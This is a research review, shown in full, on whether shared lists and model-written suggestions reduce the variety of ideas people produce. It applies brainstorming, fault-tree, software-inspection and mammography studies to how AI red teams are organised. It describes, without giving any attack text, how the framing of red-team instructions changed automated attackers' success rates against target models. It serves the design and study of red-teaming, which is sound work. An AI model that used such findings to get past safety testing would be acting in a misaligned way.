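Both contests also rewarded finding one excellent answer, while a red team needs to find many different failures. Bernstein and colleagues say their results may not hold where the number of distinct solutions matters more than their quality. Sharing is therefore better suited to refining a known attack than to looking for new kinds of failure.

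A list in the opening briefing also differs in timing, because it reaches testers before they have produced any ideas of their own. In the groups that shared occasionally, members made three attempts on their own before they first saw anyone else's route. The contest's third group worked separately for a week and still tried 25 approaches, only two fewer than the closed group.

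## Brainstorming experiments with AI-generated ideas

Researchers have repeated the classic brainstorming comparisons with a language model supplying some of the ideas. In most of these experiments, people with a model's help produced more similar ideas than people without it. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite with 844 participants. Their comparison group read other people's ideas, while most of the other experiments compared AI help with no help, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

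### Many people, one toy

Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects and find new uses for household items. Some used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and others used a web search or no tool. Outside judges rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the results from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* and reported that the advantage ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations across six experiments.

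Each participant had submitted one idea, and the judges scored each idea separately. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* to measure how much the ideas overlapped. One task was to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Among participants who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other people's, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Every idea from the unaided group was unique.

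Across five experiments, 37 of 45 statistical comparisons showed significantly less diversity with ChatGPT. Many of the comparisons reuse the same people's ideas, so they aren't all independent. The institute presents the toy task as a striking example, so the overlap in other tasks was probably smaller. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that one experiment showed no clear drop, and that the researchers suggest its task left little room for variety even without ChatGPT.

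The name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" is so odd that it almost certainly came from the chatbot. The toy result is therefore better evidence of what happens when people pass on a model's answer than of how the model affects their own thinking. Either one would narrow a red team's pooled ideas just as much. Part of the overlap also arose because participants often typed similar prompts. A leader who writes one prompt for the whole team removes whatever variety the testers' own wording would have added.

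In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) used something closer to a list of suggestions. In their online experiment, 293 people wrote short stories, and some could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, with the largest gains among less creative writers, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another. Because each person wrote only one story, the experiment can't show whether AI ideas would narrow the range a writer explores over several stories.

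### Wider for each person, narrower for the group

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) collected many ideas from each person, so it could measure the range of each person's ideas separately from the range of the whole group's. The analysis covered 33 people, each of whom did two tasks with ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with vague advice for artists, such as "Turn it upside down". The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Participants had eight minutes for each task and were told to look for ideas that nobody else would have.

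People produced more ideas, in more categories, with ChatGPT than with the cards. The ideas within one person's list were about equally similar with either tool, but ideas from different people were more alike with ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the chatbot gave different users similar ideas and did not make each user more fixated. The invented team of five showed the same pattern of more variety in each person's list and more overlap across the group.

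The cards may have made people's ideas more varied than they would have been with no tool, because different users draw different cards and the cards contain no finished ideas to copy. This could explain some of the gap between the two tools. The sample is also small.

In *Homogenization Effects*, Anderson and colleagues also describe an essay-writing experiment by Padmakumar and He that tested two related models. Essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, but not when they wrote with the original version. This fits the evidence that later training makes a model's answers less varied. It also suggests that the narrowing comes from the model's suggestions rather than from simply having a model's help, since both groups wrote with a model.

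*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) looked more closely at what people contribute themselves. In the study, 75 students, nearly all from an informatics department, had ten minutes to suggest ways to reduce food waste. About half could press a button to get three ideas from GPT-3.5 and copy any they liked into their own list.

| Median per person | No AI | With AI, own ideas only | With AI, including copied ideas |
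|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Categories | 3 | No significant difference | 5 |

Students with the button wrote fewer ideas of their own, and those who pressed it more often wrote fewer still. The number of categories their own ideas covered did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to detect anything smaller than a fairly large effect. Some students said the suggestions had inspired them, but how stimulated they felt was not significantly related to how many ideas they wrote themselves or how varied those ideas were. It was related to the length and variety of the combined list, so they may have mistaken a longer list for a better flow of ideas.

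A red-team leader who surveyed testers after handing out a list could get the same misleading answer. The students' combined lists covered a wider range of ideas, so the tool worked from an individual's point of view. But the researchers did not pool the lists, so the experiment can't show how much of that extra range was the same for everyone.

### An experiment in which AI ideas increased diversity

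Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people for creative uses for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, participants read some example ideas, ranked them by creativity and then submitted one idea of their own. In the control condition, all six examples came from people who had just done the same task. In the other conditions, ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, had written a few or many of the examples. Some participants saw labels on the AI-written examples.

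When many of the examples were AI-written, the pool of submitted ideas became more diverse. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they were unlabeled. A delta of 0.31 means that a random value from the group with many AI examples would be higher than one from the control group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With only a few AI examples, diversity rose slightly when they were unlabeled (0.11) and did not rise significantly when they were labeled. A scoring model rated the ideas as equally original in every condition.

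In the control group, each person saw the six latest ideas, so two people in a row had five of their six examples in common. In effect, they worked from a slowly changing shared list written by other people. Their ideas grew more alike as they went on, with the typical embedding distance falling by about 0.07 over a chain of 20 people. In the conditions with many AI examples, the distance stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted the convergence caused by people reading one another's ideas.

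The experiment therefore compares AI examples with human examples, which is one of the comparisons a fair test of shared lists needs. It can't show that AI examples are better than no examples, because every participant saw some. A red team that already circulates its members' latest attacks is much like the control group and might gain variety from a model's suggestions. Members who work separately don't converge on each other's attacks, so the suggestions couldn't help them in the same way.

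### Borrowed metaphors and polished ones

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) did include people who worked without examples. They recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, and asked them for metaphors about four experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class ever. Each metaphor came with a short explanation.

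The writers worked under one of three conditions. Some had no AI. Others, in the condition Dong and Yakura call AI ideation, received five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, which they could copy, adapt, ignore or replace with a new set. The rest, in the AI refinement condition, wrote their own metaphor first, then received five suggested explanations for it. Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others written about the same experience in the same condition, so a higher number means less variety.

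| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI refinement | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI ideation | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI ideation made the metaphors significantly more alike, while AI refinement left them about as varied as they were without AI. But when Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, both kinds of AI help made the pool more uniform. Refinement seems to have made people's wording more similar without changing their ideas. A study of red-teamers that scored whole attack descriptions could mistake similar wording for similar ideas, especially if the testers had used a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

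Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. With AI ideation, the gap fell from 0.024 to 0.006, a difference Dong and Yakura describe as undetectable. But the change in the gap could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that AI suggestions harm the most varied contributors most. The question matters for red teams that recruit testers from many countries expecting them to think of different failures.

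On a 100-point scale, AI ideation raised independent readers' ratings of the metaphors' aptness and explanation by three to four points. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by about five points for native speakers but did not rise significantly for non-native speakers. The gains in novelty were largest among the weakest metaphors. Writers who want good ratings therefore have a reason to use AI ideation, even though it makes the whole pool of metaphors less varied.

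Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the human writers with three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b. They gave each model a description of each real participant's background and had it write metaphors in that person's place. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human one, including the pool from people who had received AI suggestions. If diversity is one minus the similarity score, the most varied simulated pool was about 75% as diverse as the pool from unaided people, while the pool from people with AI suggestions was about 93% as diverse.

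Having the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages and then translate helped, but it did not close the gap. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their word choices more random, also increased variety, but only to a level that no model except GPT-4o mini exceeded. It did so at the highest setting, when 14% of its words were gibberish. A team leader who invents twenty characters and asks a model for one attack hypothesis from each should therefore not expect the variety of twenty people. However, metaphors are very different from attacks, and nobody has run this comparison with red-teamers.

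### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | AI ideas people received | Comparison | Ideas per person, per task | Effect on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Answers from a live chatbot | Web search or no help | One | Narrower |
| Doshi and Hauser | Story ideas | No help | One | Narrower |
| Anderson and colleagues | Answers from a live chatbot | Cards with vague advice | Many | Narrower |
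| *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* | Three ideas per click | No help | Many | Not measured |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Examples mixed with other people's | Other people's examples | One | Wider |
| Dong and Yakura, AI ideation | Five metaphors | No help | One | Narrower |
| Dong and Yakura, AI refinement | Five explanations for the writer's own metaphor | No help | One | No clear change |

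Ashkinaze and colleagues offer another explanation for their result. Their participants only saw AI ideas, while people in earlier experiments worked with a chatbot, and working with one may narrow ideas in a way that reading does not. The metaphor experiment counts against this. Its writers saw five suggestions before they started and did not have to talk to a chatbot, yet their metaphors still became more alike.

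Copying may explain more. Dong and Yakura told participants they could submit a suggestion unchanged, and the food-waste students had a button for doing so. Ashkinaze and colleagues presented the examples as inspiration and then asked each participant for their own idea. Participants could still reword an example, but the instructions gave them less reason to. If this is right, a list that testers treat as tasks to work through will narrow a team more than the same list offered as background reading.

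The simplest remaining explanation for the differing results is that the comparison groups read different things. People who read AI suggestions produced ideas that were more alike than those of people who read nothing, but less alike than those of people who read a chain of one another's ideas. Both findings can be true, but the experiments also used different tasks and models, so only an experiment with all three groups could settle whether the comparison group explains the difference.

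None of these experiments tested a single fixed list. In the chatbot and metaphor experiments, the model wrote new suggestions for each person, which left some variety between people even when the answers were similar. A team that shares one list loses that variety. But a list of twenty hypotheses gives testers more to choose from than five metaphors do, so two testers who each borrow one item are less likely to pick the same one.

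### What the combined evidence adds

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. People with AI help scored slightly higher for creativity than people without it (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40).

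The diversity figure rests on much less evidence than readers might expect from the number of studies. It comes from six comparisons in four studies, with 1,017 participants, and the results vary widely. Without the most extreme comparison, the effect shrinks to −0.66. Two of the four studies concerned short stories, one research proposals and one business ideas. Judging by its title, one of the short-story studies compared people's stories with models' stories, which wouldn't show how AI help affects what people write.

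Holzner and colleagues' review used Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment only to compare the creativity of people and models. Its average diversity effect of −0.86 leaves out the experiment's diversity result, which was in the opposite direction. The experiment had 844 participants, nearly as many as the four averaged studies combined. It had no group that worked without help, which may be a good reason to leave it out. Still, −0.86 is best read as an estimate of AI's effect on people who would otherwise work from nothing, and a team that already shares ideas should expect a different effect.

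A newer meta-analysis of 19 studies and 61 effect sizes, by de Rooij and Biskjaer, also found a significant loss of variety between people, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. The loss was greatest when participants had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and smaller for open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Looking for failures in a particular AI system is closer to the first kind of task.

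De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike on new tasks after they stop using AI, though this result is tentative because few of the studies tested it. If the same happens in red-teaming, taking the list away halfway through an exercise would not fully restore the variety of the testers' ideas.

### Old models and new ones

In the individual experiments described above, people received ideas from GPT-4o or older OpenAI models, most often GPT-3.5. These models are several generations old as of December 2026, so today's models could give a team more varied suggestions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared models of different ages on product ideas for students and found that newer models produced more diverse sets than older ones, but less diverse sets than people did. The researchers also reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the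 AI-written ideas were less varied than the human ones in all three.

Generating more ideas also helps. When the researchers increased the number of AI-written product ideas from 100 to 1,000, the set covered almost as much of the range of possible ideas as people's ideas did, though it still missed some areas that people had explored. A red-team leader can't give testers 1,000 hypotheses to read, but could ask an AI for that many and choose a varied selection.

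These comparisons provide some of the human baselines missing from research on how varied models' answers are. Another comes from Wenger and Kenett, who gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Dolan reports in the same article that the chatbots individually did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were significantly more alike than people's. Newer models may therefore reduce the narrowing effect without removing it. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments on people to find out, because a more varied model could also write more appealing suggestions that people copy more often.

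### From creative tasks to red-teaming

The experiments are most relevant to the first minutes of a red-teaming exercise, when testers decide what to try. In Anthropic's early exercise, crowdworkers wrote a short plan before talking to the AI assistant. Writing that plan is much like the tasks in these experiments, because in both cases people write a short answer to an open question without yet knowing whether the idea will work. If those workers had seen suggestions from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, their plans would probably have overlapped more, but the experiments give no reliable estimate of how much more.

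Red-teaming becomes less like brainstorming once testers try their ideas on the system, because they see within seconds whether each one worked. Nobody in the brainstorming experiments could find out whether a toy would sell or a food-waste scheme would succeed. Quick results could weaken a list's influence. If the developer has already fixed the well-known failures that models tend to suggest, testers will soon run out of listed ideas that work and have to think of others. But if one listed attack succeeds, every tester has the same lead to follow, and the team may spend its time on variations of it. Constant access to other people's results had that effect in the route-planning experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer.

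The amount of time testers have also matters. In most of the experiments, people submitted one idea for each task, so anyone who borrowed an idea could not submit their own. A tester with a week can try all twenty items on a list and still have days left. In the food-waste experiment, people could submit as many ideas as they liked, and there was no significant loss in the categories they reached by themselves. But Anderson and colleagues also let people submit many ideas and still found that the ideas overlapped more. More time should reduce the loss, but only if testers spend it on ideas that the list did not give them.

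In creative tasks, ideas succeed if people like them, but a red team needs ideas that turn out to be true. Higher ratings for AI-aided toys and metaphors are therefore not evidence that red-teamers would find more failures with AI-aided attack hypotheses. Lower diversity also doesn't prove lower coverage.

Red-teaming may also have less variety to lose. People can invent almost endless toys from a fan and a brick, but a given system fails in a limited number of ways, and unaided testers already share favourites such as role-play. The one brainstorming experiment without a clear drop in diversity had a task that left people little freedom. A shared list might similarly have little effect on diversity when the red-teaming brief is narrow, such as making the system reveal one particular secret. An open brief that asks for any surprising failure is more like the toy task.

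Pay could change the outcome as well. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers varied both access to AI and whether they rewarded originality or technical quality. To express how far the reward for originality counteracts the effect of AI, they calculate the share of the effect that it offsets. If AI increases the similarity of people's work by $\Delta_q$ when they are rewarded for quality and by $\Delta_o$ when they are rewarded for originality, this share is

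$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_q - \Delta_o}{\Delta_q} .$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means the reward makes no difference, and a $\rho$ of 1 means people with AI are no more alike than people without it. If a shared list raised the average similarity of testers' hypotheses by 0.04 when the organisers paid for every successful attack, and by 0.01 when they paid only for new kinds of failure, $\rho$ would be 0.75. Red-team organisers could run this comparison with their own bounties. They should score confirmed failures as well as hypotheses, since paying for novelty in Rehse and colleagues' experiment did not consistently make the chatbot's replies more varied.

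Expertise is the hardest difference to judge. The participants were mostly students, online workers and volunteers, although a third of Anderson and colleagues' sample were creative professionals, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited many people through a newsletter for such professionals. In Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI help improved creativity for laypeople (*g* = 0.65) but had almost no effect on average for participants from universities or businesses. If experienced red-teamers are like the university and business participants, a list would help them less than it would help novices.

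They might still use it, though. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, participants followed ideas labelled as AI-written more closely for the objects they found harder. The pattern comes from only five objects, and the researchers call it speculative. But if it holds for red-teaming, even experienced testers would rely on a list most when they face a well-defended system, which is also when a team most needs ideas that aren't on it.

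## Checklists, fault trees and written instructions in the search for failures

Engineers, software reviewers and radiologists used lists of possible failures long before language models could write such lists. Their work is more like red-teaming than inventing toys is, because they search for faults that already exist. A researcher who knows where the faults are can also count how many each person finds.

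### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of a failure's possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when part of one is missing, using the example of a car that won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the task and results in detail.

One group of students saw a fault tree with six kinds of cause and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named causes probably didn't cover all possibilities.

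| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
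| Where "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students given a short tree assigned most of the missing causes' share to the causes still listed. If they had noticed the gaps, they would have assigned it to "all other problems". The branches missing from the first short tree accounted for 39 of every 100 failures in the full tree, but "all other problems" rose by only about six, or 16% of the missing share. With the second short tree, the figure was 28%.

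Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. With the first short tree, the mechanics put "all other problems" at 21.5% when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other problems". The groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by short trees, though they still didn't adjust fully.

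The "correct" figures come from people who saw the full tree, not from garage records. The experiment therefore shows that estimates depend on the diagram, but not whose estimates were closest to the truth.

Red-team leaders make similar estimates when they divide up testing time. Suppose a leader divides 100 hours according to where failures seem likely. A leader who judged like the students with the first short tree would spend 14 hours on everything the list left out, while one who judged like the students with the full tree would spend 47 hours on the same failures. Adding a line for "anything else" wouldn't solve this, because the short trees already had one.

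In a second study by the same researchers, people who saw short trees also judged starting failures of every kind to be less likely. An incomplete list of attack hypotheses could likewise make the system look safer, so the developer might stop testing too soon.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the tree to be complete. They found that the effect arose mainly because the causes didn't come to mind, and that ambiguous branches made it worse. Vague headings could do the same on a red-team list. A tester who thinks of a new failure may decide that "unsafe advice" already covers it and not test it.

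Fischhoff and colleagues chose which branches to remove, whereas a real list tends to leave out whatever its author rarely hears about. Slovic and colleagues describe a related bias in which people judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many Americans. The two newspapers the researchers examined had published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as well as shape them, so the match doesn't prove that the coverage misled anyone. Model-written lists are strongest on well-known failures, so they could still encourage a similar misjudgement.

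### One checklist or three assignments

The people in the fault-tree studies estimated percentages and didn't have to find anything. In software inspection, several reviewers do search for faults. They read a specification, which describes what a program must do, before anyone writes the program, and they often work from a shared checklist.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared three ways of organising this search, using 48 graduate students in teams of three:

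- **Ad hoc.** Reviewers received a classification of fault types and no further help.
- **Checklist.** All three reviewers also received the same detailed questions, which the researchers had collected from several industrial checklists. One asked whether the specification clearly defined all the interfaces.
- **Scenarios.** Each reviewer followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for functions that were missing or ambiguous.

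Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies, in a replication also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. In both experiments, reviewers had two hours to read a document on their own, and each team then met to agree on a list of faults. One document described a water-level monitoring system and contained 42 known faults, while the other described a car's cruise control and contained 26. The researchers had not planted any of these faults.

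Because the researchers knew of these faults in advance, a team's score comes close to measuring coverage.

| Known faults found, on average | Ad hoc | Shared checklist | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

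The shared checklist didn't help in any of the four comparisons. Professionals did significantly worse with it than with the ad hoc method, but each professional average comes from only two teams, so "no benefit" is a safer conclusion than "harm".

Teams with different scenarios found the most faults every time, even though Porter and Votta estimate that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. So three people who each searched a small area carefully did better than three people who all had the broader list. Porter and Votta attribute this to the overlaps and gaps that arise when reviewers have identical, general responsibilities. A shared list could cause the same problem in a red team.

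The experiments can't confirm that explanation because the scenarios, unlike the checklist, both divided the work and gave each reviewer a detailed procedure. Separating these effects would require teams in which all three reviewers followed the same procedure. Teams that started with scenarios also had to use them for the second document, so an unusually able team could have raised the average twice. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The replication also isn't independent, because two of the researchers ran both experiments.

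In their team meetings, the professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but left out 6.7% that a member had already found alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of some faults, and that reviewers may have forgotten others or been unable to reconstruct them. A red team that keeps only the list it agrees on could lose real failures in the same way.

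Inspection is easier than red-teaming in one respect, because a specification has a fixed number of pages and a reviewer can read them all. Nobody can try every possible input to a language model, so a red team that divides up its search completely may leave large areas that nobody is assigned to test.

### Spots that the computer didn't mark

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for them to look at again.

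*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women whose screening results had been negative. Thirty-one of the women had cancers that were found before their next screening. The CAD software marked the cancer site in 16 of these cases.

| Result of each reading | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
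| Identified a cancer that was present | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Recalled a woman without cancer | 16.9% | 23.9% |

Seventeen of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with the marks. In total, the marks led to 58 more detections and 118 more false alarms, or about two for each additional detection. For a red team, a false alarm usually wastes only the time spent on a failed test, so two false alarms would often be worth accepting for one more detection.

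This is strong evidence that imperfect suggestions can help experts. But readers could have found fewer of the cancers that the software missed than they would have without it, and the overall figures might not show this. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes an over-reliance effect in which readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software is wrong.

Both findings can be true. Suppose the marks raised detection to 60% for the 16 marked cancers and lowered it to 23% for the 15 unmarked ones. The average would be 42%, as in the experiment, although readers would have become worse at finding nearly half of the cancers. A red team could likewise find more failures with a list while getting worse at finding those that aren't on it. To know whether this has happened, the team has to count listed and unlisted failures separately.

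Patterson and Kunar suggest that the marks themselves may add to the over-reliance, because a bright symbol on an image draws the eye to one place. A list that testers read before they start doesn't draw their attention in this way, so its effect could be weaker.

### How instructions change simulated attacks

Many red-teaming instructions contain short lists, such as example topics, sample attacks or definitions of harm. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer and colleagues examined what such instructions contain and then tested some of their effects on automated attackers.

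Their review covered 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and they found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the text itself: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under test, the rules of conduct, the division of roles, the method of judging success, the format for reports, the limits on time or attempts, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

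Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues point out that two exercises testing the same system for the same kind of harm may have instructions with almost nothing in common.

The experiment used real instructions from five exercises with human testers, organised by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three domains (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. Each version named either a whole domain, one part of it, or one particular harm within that part.

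An attacking model then wrote 100 attacks for each of the 45 versions and refined them automatically. The researchers tried each attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. They excluded technical failures, and another model judged which of the remaining 20,812 attempts had succeeded.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 0.217 with, 0.144 without |
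| Definitions of harm | 0.151 with, 0.187 without |
| Length | 0.180 short, 0.149 medium, 0.192 long |
| Detail | 0.183 whole domain, 0.161 part of it, 0.173 one particular harm |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that examples helped because they gave the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may have triggered a refusal. Specifying one particular harm instead of the whole domain raised the success rate from 0.207 to 0.227 for psychological harm, but lowered it from 0.192 to 0.153 for autonomy and from 0.146 to 0.125 for physical harm. The main patterns also appeared with a stronger model as the attacker.

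Although the study included 20,812 attacks, its results for examples and definitions rest on comparisons among only five original sets of instructions. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove examples at random. Each original set either had them or didn't, and all nine versions of a set kept that feature. The reported averages imply that two sets had examples and three did not, with the same split for definitions. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the sets with a feature and those without it could have contributed to the gap in results.

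The instructions also explain only a small part of the variation in which attacks succeeded. The four properties in the table account for about 6% of it in the statistical model, and adding the domain, the original instructions and the target model raises this to about 10%. Much of the rest presumably depends on the individual attack.

The experiment's most important limitation for the question of narrowing is that it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were. If examples work because attackers imitate them, they could raise the success rate while making attacks less varied. Tava found that combination when training an attacker only to succeed. Feffer and colleagues' data could perhaps settle the matter if a researcher sorted the attacks into kinds and compared the versions with and without examples.

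The attackers were also language models. People bring habits, memories and private experience to the same instructions, so their attacks might change less or in other ways. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace research with human participants.

They nevertheless conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their main evidence is that changing the domain of harm altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. These figures measure how easily attacks succeeded in the domain the instructions named, but not whether attackers looking for physical harm would have missed psychological harm.

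The practical advice is still sound. An exercise may turn up few failures in some area because the instructions never directed anyone there, and readers can't judge this unless the organisers publish or at least describe the instructions. Rewriting instructions also takes almost no effort compared with building a stronger attacker.

Feffer and colleagues may have experienced the problem. During their review, they gave an AI research tool a spreadsheet of the collected works and asked it to compare the types of instruction. They merged its output with their own conclusions where the two overlapped, and some of it inspired an early draft of their table of dimensions. They later revised every row and checked it against the original sources, but they add that the tool "may have implicitly shaped which dimensions we surfaced". Although checking sources can remove dimensions that aren't real, it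 can't restore any that the researchers might have thought of without seeing the tool's answer.

### Who chooses the categories

Fixed categories of harm also affect whose problems an exercise can find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses two criticisms of current practice. One is that companies testing their own systems tend to use categories that developers created instead of ones that users might describe. The other is that the best-known lists of risks are too general for most exercises, because each setting has its own norms, values and ways of speaking.

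Kennedy and colleagues describe a 2024 public exercise in the United States in which 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser produce errors or nonsensical plans, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a clear failure for a film guide, but a general list of AI harms would probably not mention them. The organisers still decided what counted as a failure, so the exercise replaced one set of fixed categories with a more specific one.

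At a follow-up event at a security conference, testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise looked for failures in office software under six risk categories. They also assessed how useful those categories were. Kennedy and colleagues don't report whether this assessment revealed failures that the categories had missed, but asking testers to make it at least gives them a reason to notice such failures.

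A model-written list could have the same weakness as a developer's categories. A leader who asks a model for "ways an AI system can fail" will probably get headings that companies and standards bodies have already published. The leader should get a more relevant list by describing the people who will use the system and what they would count as a failure, though that description would reflect the leader's idea of those people.

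### The case for a list

Lists are useful mainly for keeping people from overlooking known failures. The fault-tree experiments support this, but they also support the opposite point, that a list can lead people to overlook causes it omits. Students who saw all six causes gave weight to causes that the other groups largely ignored.

A list doesn't have to contain finished hypotheses to prevent such omissions. Slovic and colleagues list general ways in which experts overlook a route to disaster, such as failing to expect that separate safety systems will fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables that controlled them were too close together. A red-team list could include the question of whether two protections share a weakness and leave each tester to look for one. This leaves more room for different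 answers than a ready-made attack does. But the questions in the inspection experiments were general too, and they didn't help. Porter and Votta argue that checklists fail partly because they offer no concrete strategy for answering their questions, so a red-team question would probably need to come with a suggested way to investigate it.

Lists also make exercises comparable. If testers get different instructions for two versions of a chatbot, nobody can tell whether a lower attack success rate comes from a safer chatbot or from the new instructions. Using the same list and method for both versions rules out the second explanation. Shared categories also let two teams record the same failure under the same name. As sources of such categories, Kennedy and colleagues mention MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and a risk profile for generative AI from the US standards agency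 NIST.

Comparing versions of a system on a fixed list of tests becomes less informative as developers repair the listed failures. A later version can pass every test while unlisted failures remain as common as before, so a rising score is weak evidence that the system as a whole has become safer.

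## People testing AI systems with model-written suggestions

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned red-teamers to work with or without the same model-written list and then measured the combined range of each group's ideas. In the closest studies, people received model-written suggestions while they tested an AI system, listed its possible harms or judged security threats. Most of these people were students, crowdworkers or technology staff, not professional red-teamers, and most of the suggestions came from models that are now several generations old. The studies mainly measured what each person found, so they are better evidence about the range of individuals' ideas than about the combined range of a group's.

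### Wider searches by individuals

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, ran the closest controlled test. Their tool, Weaver, helps people decide what to test. The tester enters a subject, such as "feminism", and a language model lists related concepts, using 25 relations such as "is a type of" and "is motivated by". Repeating this for each listed concept produces a branching map.

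The full map would overwhelm a tester, so the first screen has only ten concepts. To choose them, the software looks for the set of ten with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i<j} d_{ij} + \alpha \sum_i r_i ,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the embedding distance between two of the concepts, $r_i$ is the relevance of one concept to the subject, and $\alpha$ sets how much relevance counts. The first sum favours concepts that differ from one another, and the second keeps them on the subject. Two testers with the same map would start from the same ten concepts, so the first screen is much like a shared list. After that they can diverge, because each can open different branches and add new concepts.

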